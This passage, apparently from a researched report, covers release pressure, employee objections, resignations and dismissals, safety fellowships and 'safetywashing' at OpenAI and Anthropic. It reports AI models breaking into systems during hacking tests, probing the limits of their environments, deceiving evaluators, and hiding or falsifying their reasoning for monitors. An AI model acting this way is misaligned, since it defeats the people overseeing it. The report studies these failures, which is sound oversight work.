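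Gioino compares this with earlier statements by the companies. OpenAI had said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic had said it ran its models without the filters and monitoring it normally adds to public versions, because it wanted to measure what the models themselves could do.

This is a good reason to switch off filters in a test of hacking ability, but the company then has to rely on isolating the model. Anthropic later found that the hacking filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. The same reason doesn't justify leaving safeguards off when employees use a model for everyday work, and Chan's broader claim about internal use needs evidence from that setting too.

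Both companies commented on internal models again in November, when Mills (2026) reported their employees' concerns in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of its models. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. This is a weaker answer because slower releases don't by themselves make internal use safer.

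Anthropic now runs monitors that can stop a test or training run when a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It has also extended its review of records to nearly all internal use of AI agents. In 2026, the evaluation group METR found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, which OpenAI has since extended.

### How strongly each case points to release pressure

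Very few of these decisions have a documented deadline. The table grades each case by how well the evidence links the decision to pressure to put a model into use early.

| Case | Evidence of pressure | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's flawed training environments | The company says that it produced them faster than it could vet them | Fairly strong for speed, weaker for release dates |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update | It launched despite testers' doubts, citing users' approval | Moderate |
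| Anthropic's choice between versions of Mythos 5 | It preferred the more usable version before settling the doubts about alignment training | Moderate |
| Safeguards missing in everyday internal use | Chan and Manning's general warning, with no specific case | Weak |
| The four break-ins during tests | A misunderstanding that went unnoticed for months | Weak |
| Safeguards switched off for hacking tests | The companies did this on purpose, to measure ability | Very weak |

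The first case ranks highest because Anthropic itself describes work moving faster than the checks on it. Anthropic doesn't say why it wanted so many environments so quickly. Competition is a likely reason, but Anthropic would want a better model even if it had no rivals.

OpenAI chose the version of GPT-4o that people liked using, and Anthropic did the same with Mythos 5. The commercial pressure to do so would have existed even without a launch date. Two more weeks would have helped only if OpenAI had used them to investigate what its testers had noticed, or Anthropic had used them to find out whether its alignment training worked.

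## What happens when employees object

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o even though some of its testers thought the model felt slightly off. The people deciding on the launch knew about the testers' unease. Many concerns never get that far because someone doesn't pass them on, perhaps for a sensible reason.

### From the engineer to the launch date

An engineer at OpenAI who notices something odd will usually tell a manager or the launch team before the company's internal Safety Advisory Group, senior management or the board hears of it. The table lists where a concern can stop being passed on.

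| Who has the concern | Why it may go no further |
|---|---|
| The person who notices it | They can't put it into numbers, or they expect to suffer for raising it |
| A manager or the launch team | They weigh it against measured benefits, as OpenAI did with the testers' unease |
| An internal safety group | Its members judge the risk acceptable, or the company's framework doesn't cover it |
| Senior management | They accept the concern but give the time or the chips to something else |
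| The board | Directors see only a summary |
| Former employees | They have signed an agreement not to criticise the company |

Most serious concerns can fail to reach the board even if nobody who handles them is hostile to safety. If people at each of the first four stages pass on 70% of these concerns, only 24% will get there. The company can't simply abolish the stages, because most worries before a launch turn out to be minor, and directors who heard all of them would soon stop paying attention.

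### What ethics staff told interviewers

The closest studies of this process concern "responsible AI" staff, who look for problems such as bias before a product goes on sale. *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 26 practitioners from 19 organisations, who most often described a lack of accountability, badly informed trade-offs against performance, and incentives that worked against them. Their employers tended to act only under outside pressure.

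Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*, interviewed about 25 people with similar jobs and found three main obstacles. Product launches dominated everyone's priorities, ethics was hard to express in the metrics companies use to set goals, and companies reorganised their teams so often that ethics staff lost the contacts they relied on. A concern could be dropped because the one manager who understood it had moved to another department. People who raised concerns took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

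Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 for *It's about power* (2023), asking about ethical concerns the engineers had identified themselves. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Even engineers in a fairly strong position often couldn't resolve them, because of their employer's incentives or their own insecure circumstances. Widder and colleagues concluded that teaching engineers to spot problems is not enough if they have no power to fix them.

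All three studies support the explanation that researchers know and agree but cannot act, though none shows how often this happens. People with a frustrating story may be more willing to give an interview, and engineers may forget concerns that a manager dealt with quickly. The studies also predate the current race, and most participants worked on ordinary products rather than frontier models. Newer interviews haven't filled the gap. For example, the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 discussed what they expected from automated AI research, not what had happened to their objections.

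### When a warning sign becomes normal

A concern can also disappear because people have stopped seeing anything wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in one of its booster rockets had failed in cold weather. Engineers had found damage to such seals after earlier flights. Each time, they analysed the damage and decided it was within safe limits, and each safe return made it look more acceptable.

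On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. They suspected that cold made the seals less reliable but couldn't prove it from their data. NASA officials challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. Vaughan concluded that the managers had mostly followed the rules, and that schedules and budgets had caused harm earlier by shaping, over several years, what everyone regarded as normal.

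The GPT-4o launch resembles that evening, since testers who had only an impression were overruled by colleagues who had numbers. But it was a single decision and didn't follow years of drift. The idea of gradual drift fits some of Anthropic's mistakes better. Its reviewers had dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. It also ran hacking tests for months with an internet connection that nobody had checked, probably because tests against made-up targets had come to seem harmless.

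Anthropic raised its published estimate of the risk from misaligned models after the break-ins, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of deception. These decisions also count against the idea that people at these companies had fully normalised such behaviour, since they would then have found a reason to call it acceptable.

Some employees also see the danger clearly. In the open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Speaking to Time about colleagues who stayed, Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people try to make their own work safe even if they think there is a decent chance that "the whole thing just spirals out of control". A newcomer might help an engineer who has stopped noticing a fault, but Coxon's colleagues,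 if he describes them accurately, have noticed the danger and concluded that they can't change anything.

### Speaking up and leaving

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty keeps people there long enough to try voice. Managers take complaints more seriously from someone who might leave, but the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, so the organisation loses its best critics.

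Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in May 2024 fits this account well. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time before reaching a "breaking point", so he had raised his objections before leaving. When he left, OpenAI lost a leading critic who was also a leading alignment researcher, and within two weeks he had joined its rival Anthropic.

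Unlike Leike, many former colleagues could not publicly explain why they left. Vox reported that month that OpenAI's exit agreements banned departing employees from ever criticising the company or mentioning the ban. Anyone who refused to sign could lose vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused even though he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth.

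Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and hadn't known about it. But Vox then published company documents with similar terms that carried his signature. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from the ban.

While the agreements were in force, outsiders could learn very little from former employees' silence. Suppose 30 of every 100 people who left had serious concerns about safety, and 15 of them would have said so if they were free to. If 14 of those 15 signed the agreements, the public would hear one critic and might assume the other 99 were content. The company also loses information, because its directors learn about such concerns partly from the press.

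In June 2024, 13 current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- no agreements that ban criticism about risks
- an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation
- a culture in which employees may criticise the company openly
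- no retaliation against people who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

OpenAI replied that it agreed debate was important and that it already had an anonymous hotline. Six of the 13 signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, so they evidently didn't trust the company to take public criticism well.

The last principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee decides when the other channels have failed. The employee could be wrong about that or reveal something that helps an attacker. But the signatories asked for it because ordinary whistleblower protections mostly cover illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared came from legal conduct.

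### Three resignations in 2026

Coxon announced on September 8, 2026 that he was leaving the industry after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, not fake. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems.

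The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%. According to Stanciuc, Hubinger thought the company was doing what it could but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on course to find one. Coxon left and Hubinger stayed, though they agree about the danger. They probably disagree about how much good they can do inside the company.

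*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes a choice between what Hirschman called exit and voice. Benton left Anthropic in late August to join METR, and argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Benton thinks Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face break-in partly through luck. A move like this is exit, but it can also strengthen someone's voice, because METR publishes its findings and Anthropic can't fire METR's staff.

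David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October is harder to explain by a lack of influence, because he oversaw safety reports and had helped draft the company's safety framework. He attacked iterative deployment and also blamed the company's culture, writing that it "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, as The Express Tribune reports. A Chinese-language account of his essay, 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), adds that he wanted the discussion to go deeper than particular rules or new laws. If someone who helped write the rules thinks they didn't make the company careful enough, another rule of the same kind may not help much.

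OpenAI's spokesperson replied, "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company had done so at least once, cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra a few days earlier. But Robinson's complaint was about the usual pace of work, and one cancelled launch isn't enough to judge that complaint.

People who resign in public tend to have strong views and enough money to leave, so they are not representative of employees in general. If 1% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees resigned in protest over a year, that would be 53 people, enough for newspapers to run one such story every week. The employees who stayed would not all be satisfied, as Hubinger's reply shows.

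爱范儿 reports that some readers wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. The request seems fair, but the answer wouldn't always count against the critic. Critics who still hold shares risk their own money by attacking the company, and those who have sold all their shares have no financial stake either way.

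### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, two days before Robinson's essay, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal's sources alleged that confidential information had gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

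Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's request. Balesni had worked on the same investigation, and Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A week after the dismissals, they published a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, give this account:

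| Researcher | What they say happened |
|---|---|
| Korbak | He shared information with METR as his job required and tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing during the investigation |
| Balesni | He was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Wang | She had permission to read an executive's email for recruiting and asked the IT department to end it, which it failed to do; she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes |

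All three also denied being the source of a news article about OpenAI's Astra model. They said rumours were circulating about a memo to the board, which nobody at OpenAI had raised with them.

OpenAI rejected the dismissed researchers' account. In a statement quoted by Kelvin Chan (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

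Outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers' account is detailed, and OpenAI could contradict it if it were false, but the researchers also chose what to include. OpenAI may be unable to describe the information without revealing it, and a company with dangerous models has good reason to guard its secrets. 爱范儿 quotes Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July. He didn't think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret they liked, but he thought that whether dismissal was justified depended heavily on the type of information.

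Whatever OpenAI's motive was, the dismissals could discourage other employees from raising concerns. Suppose an engineer would lose $5 million in unvested shares if dismissed. If the engineer used to put the chance of dismissal for raising a concern at 0.1% and now puts it at 2%, the expected cost of speaking up has risen from $5,000 to $100,000. Since OpenAI hasn't explained which conduct was unacceptable, a cautious employee will avoid anything that might resemble it, including frank conversations with METR. Outside evaluators then learn less, even if their formal access stays the same.

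Korbak and colleagues therefore asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This would be easy to do, and it would also help OpenAI if leaks are the real problem. They also asked the company to keep Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.

Employees run less risk when they speak together. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. A company can easily fire three people but could hardly fire 394 without hurting its business. A petition suits a general demand, such as a slower pace, but is little use to a single engineer who has noticed that a particular test is broken.

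### What unnamed employees told Axios

On November 24, Axios published a report based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Mills, many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Sources said these models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some of the models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Researchers with direct knowledge feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

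The employees didn't agree on what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the problem of control, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products built with them. An executive who wanted to follow their advice would still have to choose among these approaches.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and pointed to delays in pretraining a recent model, which had allowed for more security. Apart from those delays, the replies describe what the companies may do in future, and the employees doubted that executives would follow through when a lot of money was at stake.

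Nobody outside Axios can check who the sources were, how senior they were or whether they had other grievances. Twenty-five people would be less than 0.5% of Anthropic's staff alone, and some of the sources worked at neither company. The report is therefore weak evidence of how many employees hold these views. It is better evidence that some people who know the models hold them, because some insiders have said similar things under their own names. Hubinger, for example, wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

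The fear about profits has less support because it is a prediction about decisions that executives had not yet made. About a week after the report, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. That was the cautious choice, but executives could choose differently when a rival is further ahead.

### Whether to stay

Bengio published his letter on October 8, the same day the three researchers published theirs, and addressed it to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He asked those who truly prioritise safety to leave frontier companies. In his view, their safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the argument that each company, or the United States, must be first because others would be less responsible.

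Bengio wrote that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings and believed what he needed to believe to keep doing the work he loved. A safety researcher with valuable shares and interesting problems could easily do the same. But Bengio has an interest of his own, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safe AI, and the letter invites readers to join it or similar organisations. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, so he could offer at least some readers a realistic alternative.

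He conceded that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources the public doesn't have. OpenAI found the deception in GPT-6.1 Astra through its own tests before any customer used the model. An outside researcher could not have run those tests without OpenAI's permission. Although they had lost their jobs, Korbak and colleagues urged their former coworkers to keep holding OpenAI to its mission and didn't tell anyone to resign.

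Whether a safety researcher should leave in protest may depend on the job. A researcher whose tests can stop a launch gives up more influence over safety by leaving than one whose work mainly makes a model more pleasant to use. The effect also depends on how many people leave, just as the effect of refusing capabilities jobs depends on how many engineers refuse. If half of a company's safety researchers left together, the company would struggle to carry out the evaluations in its own safety framework. It might then delay its next model or release it after worse testing. Nobody knows which it would do, and people who recommend a mass departure are assuming it would delay.

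Hirschman noticed a further difficulty with leaving. A customer who switches car brands no longer has to worry about the old one, but a researcher who leaves an AI company would still suffer from a disaster it caused. People in that position can persuade themselves that they must stay to prevent something worse. This argument becomes more convincing as the organisation gets worse, so it would keep them there however reckless the company was. Researchers who stay can protect themselves against this by deciding in advance what would make them leave, such as a launch that overrides the evaluation team, and telling a colleague who will remind them.

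## Attempts to change what researchers learn and publish

Most AI researchers don't work at a frontier company, so they never get the chance to object to a launch. People who want these researchers to take safety more seriously have mainly tried giving them better things to read, requiring them to discuss harms in their papers, and paying them to work on safety. Paying them has the clearest effects, but rewards for safety work can also go to ordinary capabilities work that has been relabeled as safety.

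### What researchers like to read

A 2022 pilot study tested eight introductions to AI safety on about 28 researchers, picked at random from people who had published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. Each researcher read or watched all eight and rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

*More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, scored highest on all three ratings. A talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power was the least popular. In their comments, participants asked for experimental evidence and for the views of AI researchers. They disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

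The people who ran the study concluded that researchers prefer technical material by others in their field. Most but not all of the ratings fit this conclusion. A talk by Vael Gates, who is not a machine-learning researcher, came second for both liking and informativeness, perhaps because it reported what machine-learning researchers had said in interviews. A talk by Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, was among the less popular pieces.

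The subject may explain the ratings as well as the style does. Carlsmith's talk and an essay by Ajeya Cotra, both unpopular, discussed catastrophe most directly, so the researchers may have disliked the conclusion regardless of its presentation. Recommending only the popular pieces could leave readers comfortable with AI safety but unfamiliar with its main argument. The researchers also found Cotra's essay about as informative as two pieces they agreed with more.

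The averages are imprecise because so few people rated the pieces. If ratings of a piece typically varied by 1.5 points, the 95% interval around its average would be about 0.6 points either way, so pieces ranked next to each other could easily swap places. The organisers also set the reading order, and an early piece could have influenced opinions of later ones. A bigger problem is that people who like a text may not act on it. Field's reading experiment at least measured opinions before and after, and it found no clear change. Neither study followed readers to see whether they read more or chose different projects.

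### A paragraph about harm in every paper

In 2020 NeurIPS began to require every paper to include a statement on the work's broader impact, covering both good and bad consequences for society. The statement didn't count towards the page limit, and authors could say that it did not apply to them.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. The shortest read "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, with a rate of 25% among theory papers and 2% among applications papers.

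The rule changed what papers contained. Almost none of the famous earlier papers that Birhane and colleagues studied mentioned possible negative effects. In 2020, 80% of the impact statements used the word "negative" or a synonym. This measure is crude, because an author can use such a word without naming any harm. Words for "positive" were more common than words for "negative", at 4.6 per statement compared with 3.6, and words for strengths were about twice as common as words for limitations.

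Authors had little reason to do more, since the statements did not have to meet any standard of quality. Abuhamad (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed researchers about writing the statements. The 50 respondents expressed "nonchalance" and saw the statement as a "burden", according to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). The vast majority spent less than two hours on it, and just under half spent less than one. But 16% asked other people for help, and some supporters of the rule said the thinking it required was the most valuable part.

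Ashurst and colleagues suggest that some authors misunderstood the task, because "broader impact" sections in grant applications usually ask for benefits. Clearer guidance might have fixed this, but NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year. In 2021 it introduced a checklist that asked whether authors had discussed potential negative effects on society. Any such discussion now counted toward the page limit, and although NeurIPS allowed an extra page, authors could use it for another experiment instead.

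NeurIPS still requires the checklist in 2026, but its handbook does not require a section on broader impacts (NeurIPS, 2026).

| | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What authors must provide | A checklist with a question about effects on society | An impact statement |
| Does the discussion count towards the page limit? | Yes | No |
| Easiest answer | "N/A" with a short reason | A stock sentence that ICML supplies |

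The NeurIPS and ICML rules are both easy to satisfy. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) compares methods of survival analysis, which doctors can use to estimate how long patients will live. The paper answers the NeurIPS question with "N/A" and justifies this with one line describing itself as a benchmark analysis. For ICML, authors can use a stock sentence stating that the work has many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". A version of *Tool-Genesis* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that build their own tools, has ICML's instructions to authors under the heading "Impact Statement". These two papers may not be typical, but they show that authors can meet the rules with very little effort, at least before review.

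ICML's *Research Ethics* asks authors to discuss risks directly associated with their methods, uses or data. They need not fully address risks from general-purpose methods that other people might apply in "unforeseeable or speculative ways". This is fair to someone who has proved a theorem about optimisation, but it also excuses some of the work that most worries safety specialists. A better way to train any model isn't tied to a particular use, yet it could make many later models more dangerous.

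Reviewers at NeurIPS can flag a paper for an ethics review, and the conference may withdraw a published paper that breaks its code of ethics. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) asked volunteers to take up to five papers each. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025) reports that reviewers flagged 3.77% of submissions in 2023, under headings such as bias, privacy and research integrity. A paper on faster training would probably raise none of these concerns.

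These studies measured what authors wrote and how long they spent on it. None tested whether a statement or checklist led anyone to change or abandon a project.

### Fellowships and where people go next

Nobody seems to have published a count of university courses on AI safety, so we don't know how many computer science students encounter the subject before they start work. Short programmes outside universities publish more about themselves. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists fellowships, residencies and courses for people outside the usual academic and company routes. Most of these programmes don't require a doctorate.

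MATS, one of the largest training programs, pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers for 10 to 12 weeks. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, it had trained 446 fellows in four years, and about 80% of alumni worked directly on AI safety or security. That would be roughly 350 people, equal to about a third of the estimated 1,100 who worked full-time on AI safety in 2025. MATS has since moved to three intakes a year. According to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, it paid fellows $5,000 a month in autumn 2026, plus $8,000 a month for computing power.

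Frontier companies run fellowships too. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, each for four months. More than 65% have published work from the fellowship, and more than 35% of fellows in past cohorts then joined Anthropic full-time to work on safety. *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (Waters, 2026) describes a six-month programme at OpenAI, planned to start in September 2026.

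Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is the widest study of where fellows end up, covering 647 alumni of nine fellowships, not including Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Clay judged that about 80% still worked in AI safety, mostly at non-profits. About 4.5%, or 30 people, worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams. Clay calls the 80% a rough indication because he used no formal definition of safety work. The data also leave out alumni who don't mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have left the field may be less likely to mention it.

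*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that 78% of the 72 alumni surveyed in 2024 were working on alignment and 1.4%, or one person, on capabilities. MATS's longer-term career records show a lower ratio, with about eight alumni in safety jobs for each one in capabilities. That may still be a good result, because safety is the smaller field. If safety had 1,000 people and capabilities had 10,000, adding 80 alumni to the first and 10 to the second would grow safety by 8% and capabilities by 0.1%. But the fellowships could do more harm than good if one of those ten were exceptionally good at making models more powerful.

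None of these figures shows what the fellowships caused. People apply because they already want to work on safety, and many would have entered the field without a fellowship. In the MATS survey, 78% said their publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without the programme, but grateful alumni may overestimate its effect. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be much more informative.

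Fellowships also do little for a computer-vision specialist who has never heard of alignment, because such a person is unlikely to apply. They mostly help people who already worry about AI safety find work. Some of those people then join frontier companies, where they face the same pressure from launch dates and share prices as everyone else.

### Grants for academics

Established academics are more likely to change direction for a grant, because they need money for students and computing power. The largest recent public example is the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, charities and companies. By February 2026 its funding had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

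More than 800 teams from 466 institutions in 42 countries applied, and 60, or about one in 13, received grants. The applicants had heard of alignment and were willing to work on it, so for many of them the immediate obstacle was probably money, though many of the rejected proposals may have been weak or only loosely related to the subject.

The average grant was about £450,000, enough to support a small team for a few years. The whole fund would pay for only a fraction of the development of one leading AI system. Researchers may also find it hard to build a career on such grants, since a professor who took on a doctoral student to work on alignment would want to know there will be money in three years. In February the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that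 a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

Companies also fund academics through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes grants to the California Institute of Technology and the University of Illinois for work on biological threats and hacking by AI agents.

Some of this money will inevitably help improve capabilities. One of the 60 British grants went to a Stanford team with a training method whose results should be easier to predict. The team will test whether this predictability helps people steer a model towards safer behaviour and whether a related change speeds up training and improves performance, and the work could well do both.

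### When a safety score measures ability

If people can earn money and credit for safety work, some of them will relabel what they were already doing. Better measurement should in theory prevent this, but *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) found that a company could score better on many safety benchmarks simply by building a more capable model. "Safetywashing" is the paper's term for presenting progress in capabilities as progress in safety.

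They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They put the scores on the same scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum that varies most from model to model. This sum captured about 71% of the variation, and it became each model's capabilities score. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking agreed with the capabilities ranking.

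They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation. For *n* models with no ties, it equals 1 − 6*D*/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *D* is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Suppose five models rank 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th for ability and, in the same order, 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th for safety. Four of the models differ by one place, so *D* is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%.

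The tests of ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. A safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly is therefore hard to tell apart from another test of ability. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in research on scalable oversight | 88.8% |
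| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people have written | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

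Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general ability. Where the correlation was negative, more capable models did worse. They knew more about biological weapons, for example, so a general increase in ability doesn't make a model safer in every respect.

The formula used to measure calibration can decide the result. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. A lower score is better. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence, while model B is right 95% of the time and always gives 100% confidence. Model A is perfectly calibrated and B is overconfident, but A scores 0.24 and B scores 0.05. This is possible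 because the Brier score improves with accuracy as well as calibration. Across the chat models, it correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at 20.1%.

There is some evidence that companies use the wrong measures. The bias test BBQ includes questions that its makers meant only as a comparison. Scores on these questions correlate with ability at 76.8%, yet Google DeepMind has reported them as a safety result. Ren and colleagues blame safetywashing on companies' desire for good publicity, researchers' desire for grants, and a habit of assuming that anything from a safety team must be about safety. These explanations are plausible, but the study didn't measure how often each one applies.

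### How far the objection goes

A benchmark can correlate with models' ability and still measure something that matters. A model that gives less false medical advice is safer, whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues reply that such problems will shrink anyway as companies build better models, so safety researchers should work on problems that won't. This is good advice for a funder with limited money if the correlation lasts, but it may not, since Ren and colleagues think some older robustness tests once measured something separate from ability and no longer do.

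Supporters of alignment research can also argue that the main danger is a model whose abilities carry over to new situations while its goals do not. Ren and colleagues answer that current benchmarks do not capture this danger. They are probably right, but that is a reason to build better benchmarks. Their conclusion that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research goes well beyond what the correlations can show.

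The criticism of scalable oversight is only partly fair. Researchers in this area use hard questions to test whether an AI can help a person find answers they couldn't find alone, rather than to measure the AI's own score. Ren and colleagues respond that people stop following norms about the proper use of a benchmark once it becomes popular, and that "scalable oversight" is increasingly used to describe work that makes models better at mathematics.

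The sample of 26 models is also small. The 95% interval for a correlation of 81% runs from roughly 62% to 91%, but for one of 33% it runs from about −6% to 64%. The high correlations are fairly secure, but some of the low ones could really be high. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the study left out areas without established benchmarks, such as research on how models work inside. "Around half" refers to the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues tested, not to all safety research. To their credit, their criticism covered ETHICS, which two of them had helped create.

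The objection also applies to the evidence that the field is taking safety more seriously. Safety's share of papers at the three main conferences has grown about eightfold since 2022, but the language model that sorted the papers could have counted capabilities work labelled as safety work. Relabelling could explain part of the increase, but is unlikely to explain all of it. Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark be published with a measure of how closely its scores correlate with ability. Conferences and funders could easily require this.

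### Knowledge, rewards and proof

Fellowships seem to have done the most to change what people know, because most of Anthropic's fellows and MATS's surveyed alumni went on to publish safety research. Fellowships and grants also change incentives by letting people earn a living from safety work. How much this money improves safety depends partly on whether funders can recognise capabilities work that is presented as safety research.

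The broader-impact rule changed the text of papers, but nobody has shown that it, the checklist or a better reading list changed anyone's research. None of them gives authors much incentive to take harm seriously. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its review process and could test for an effect on research in the same way. It could ask a random half of willing authors to write about possible harms at the start of a project, then compare their finished papers with those of the other half.

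## Rules and agreements that could slow a release

Courses and grants don't give engineers more time to test a model once a manager has announced its launch date. The company has to decide to wait, or someone has to make it wait. In the United States, companies still don't need legal permission to release a frontier model. Since August 2026, regulators in the European Union have been able to order a company to restrict or withdraw one. Otherwise, restraint depends on fines, lawsuits, outside reviewers, boards and promises.

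### What the law requires

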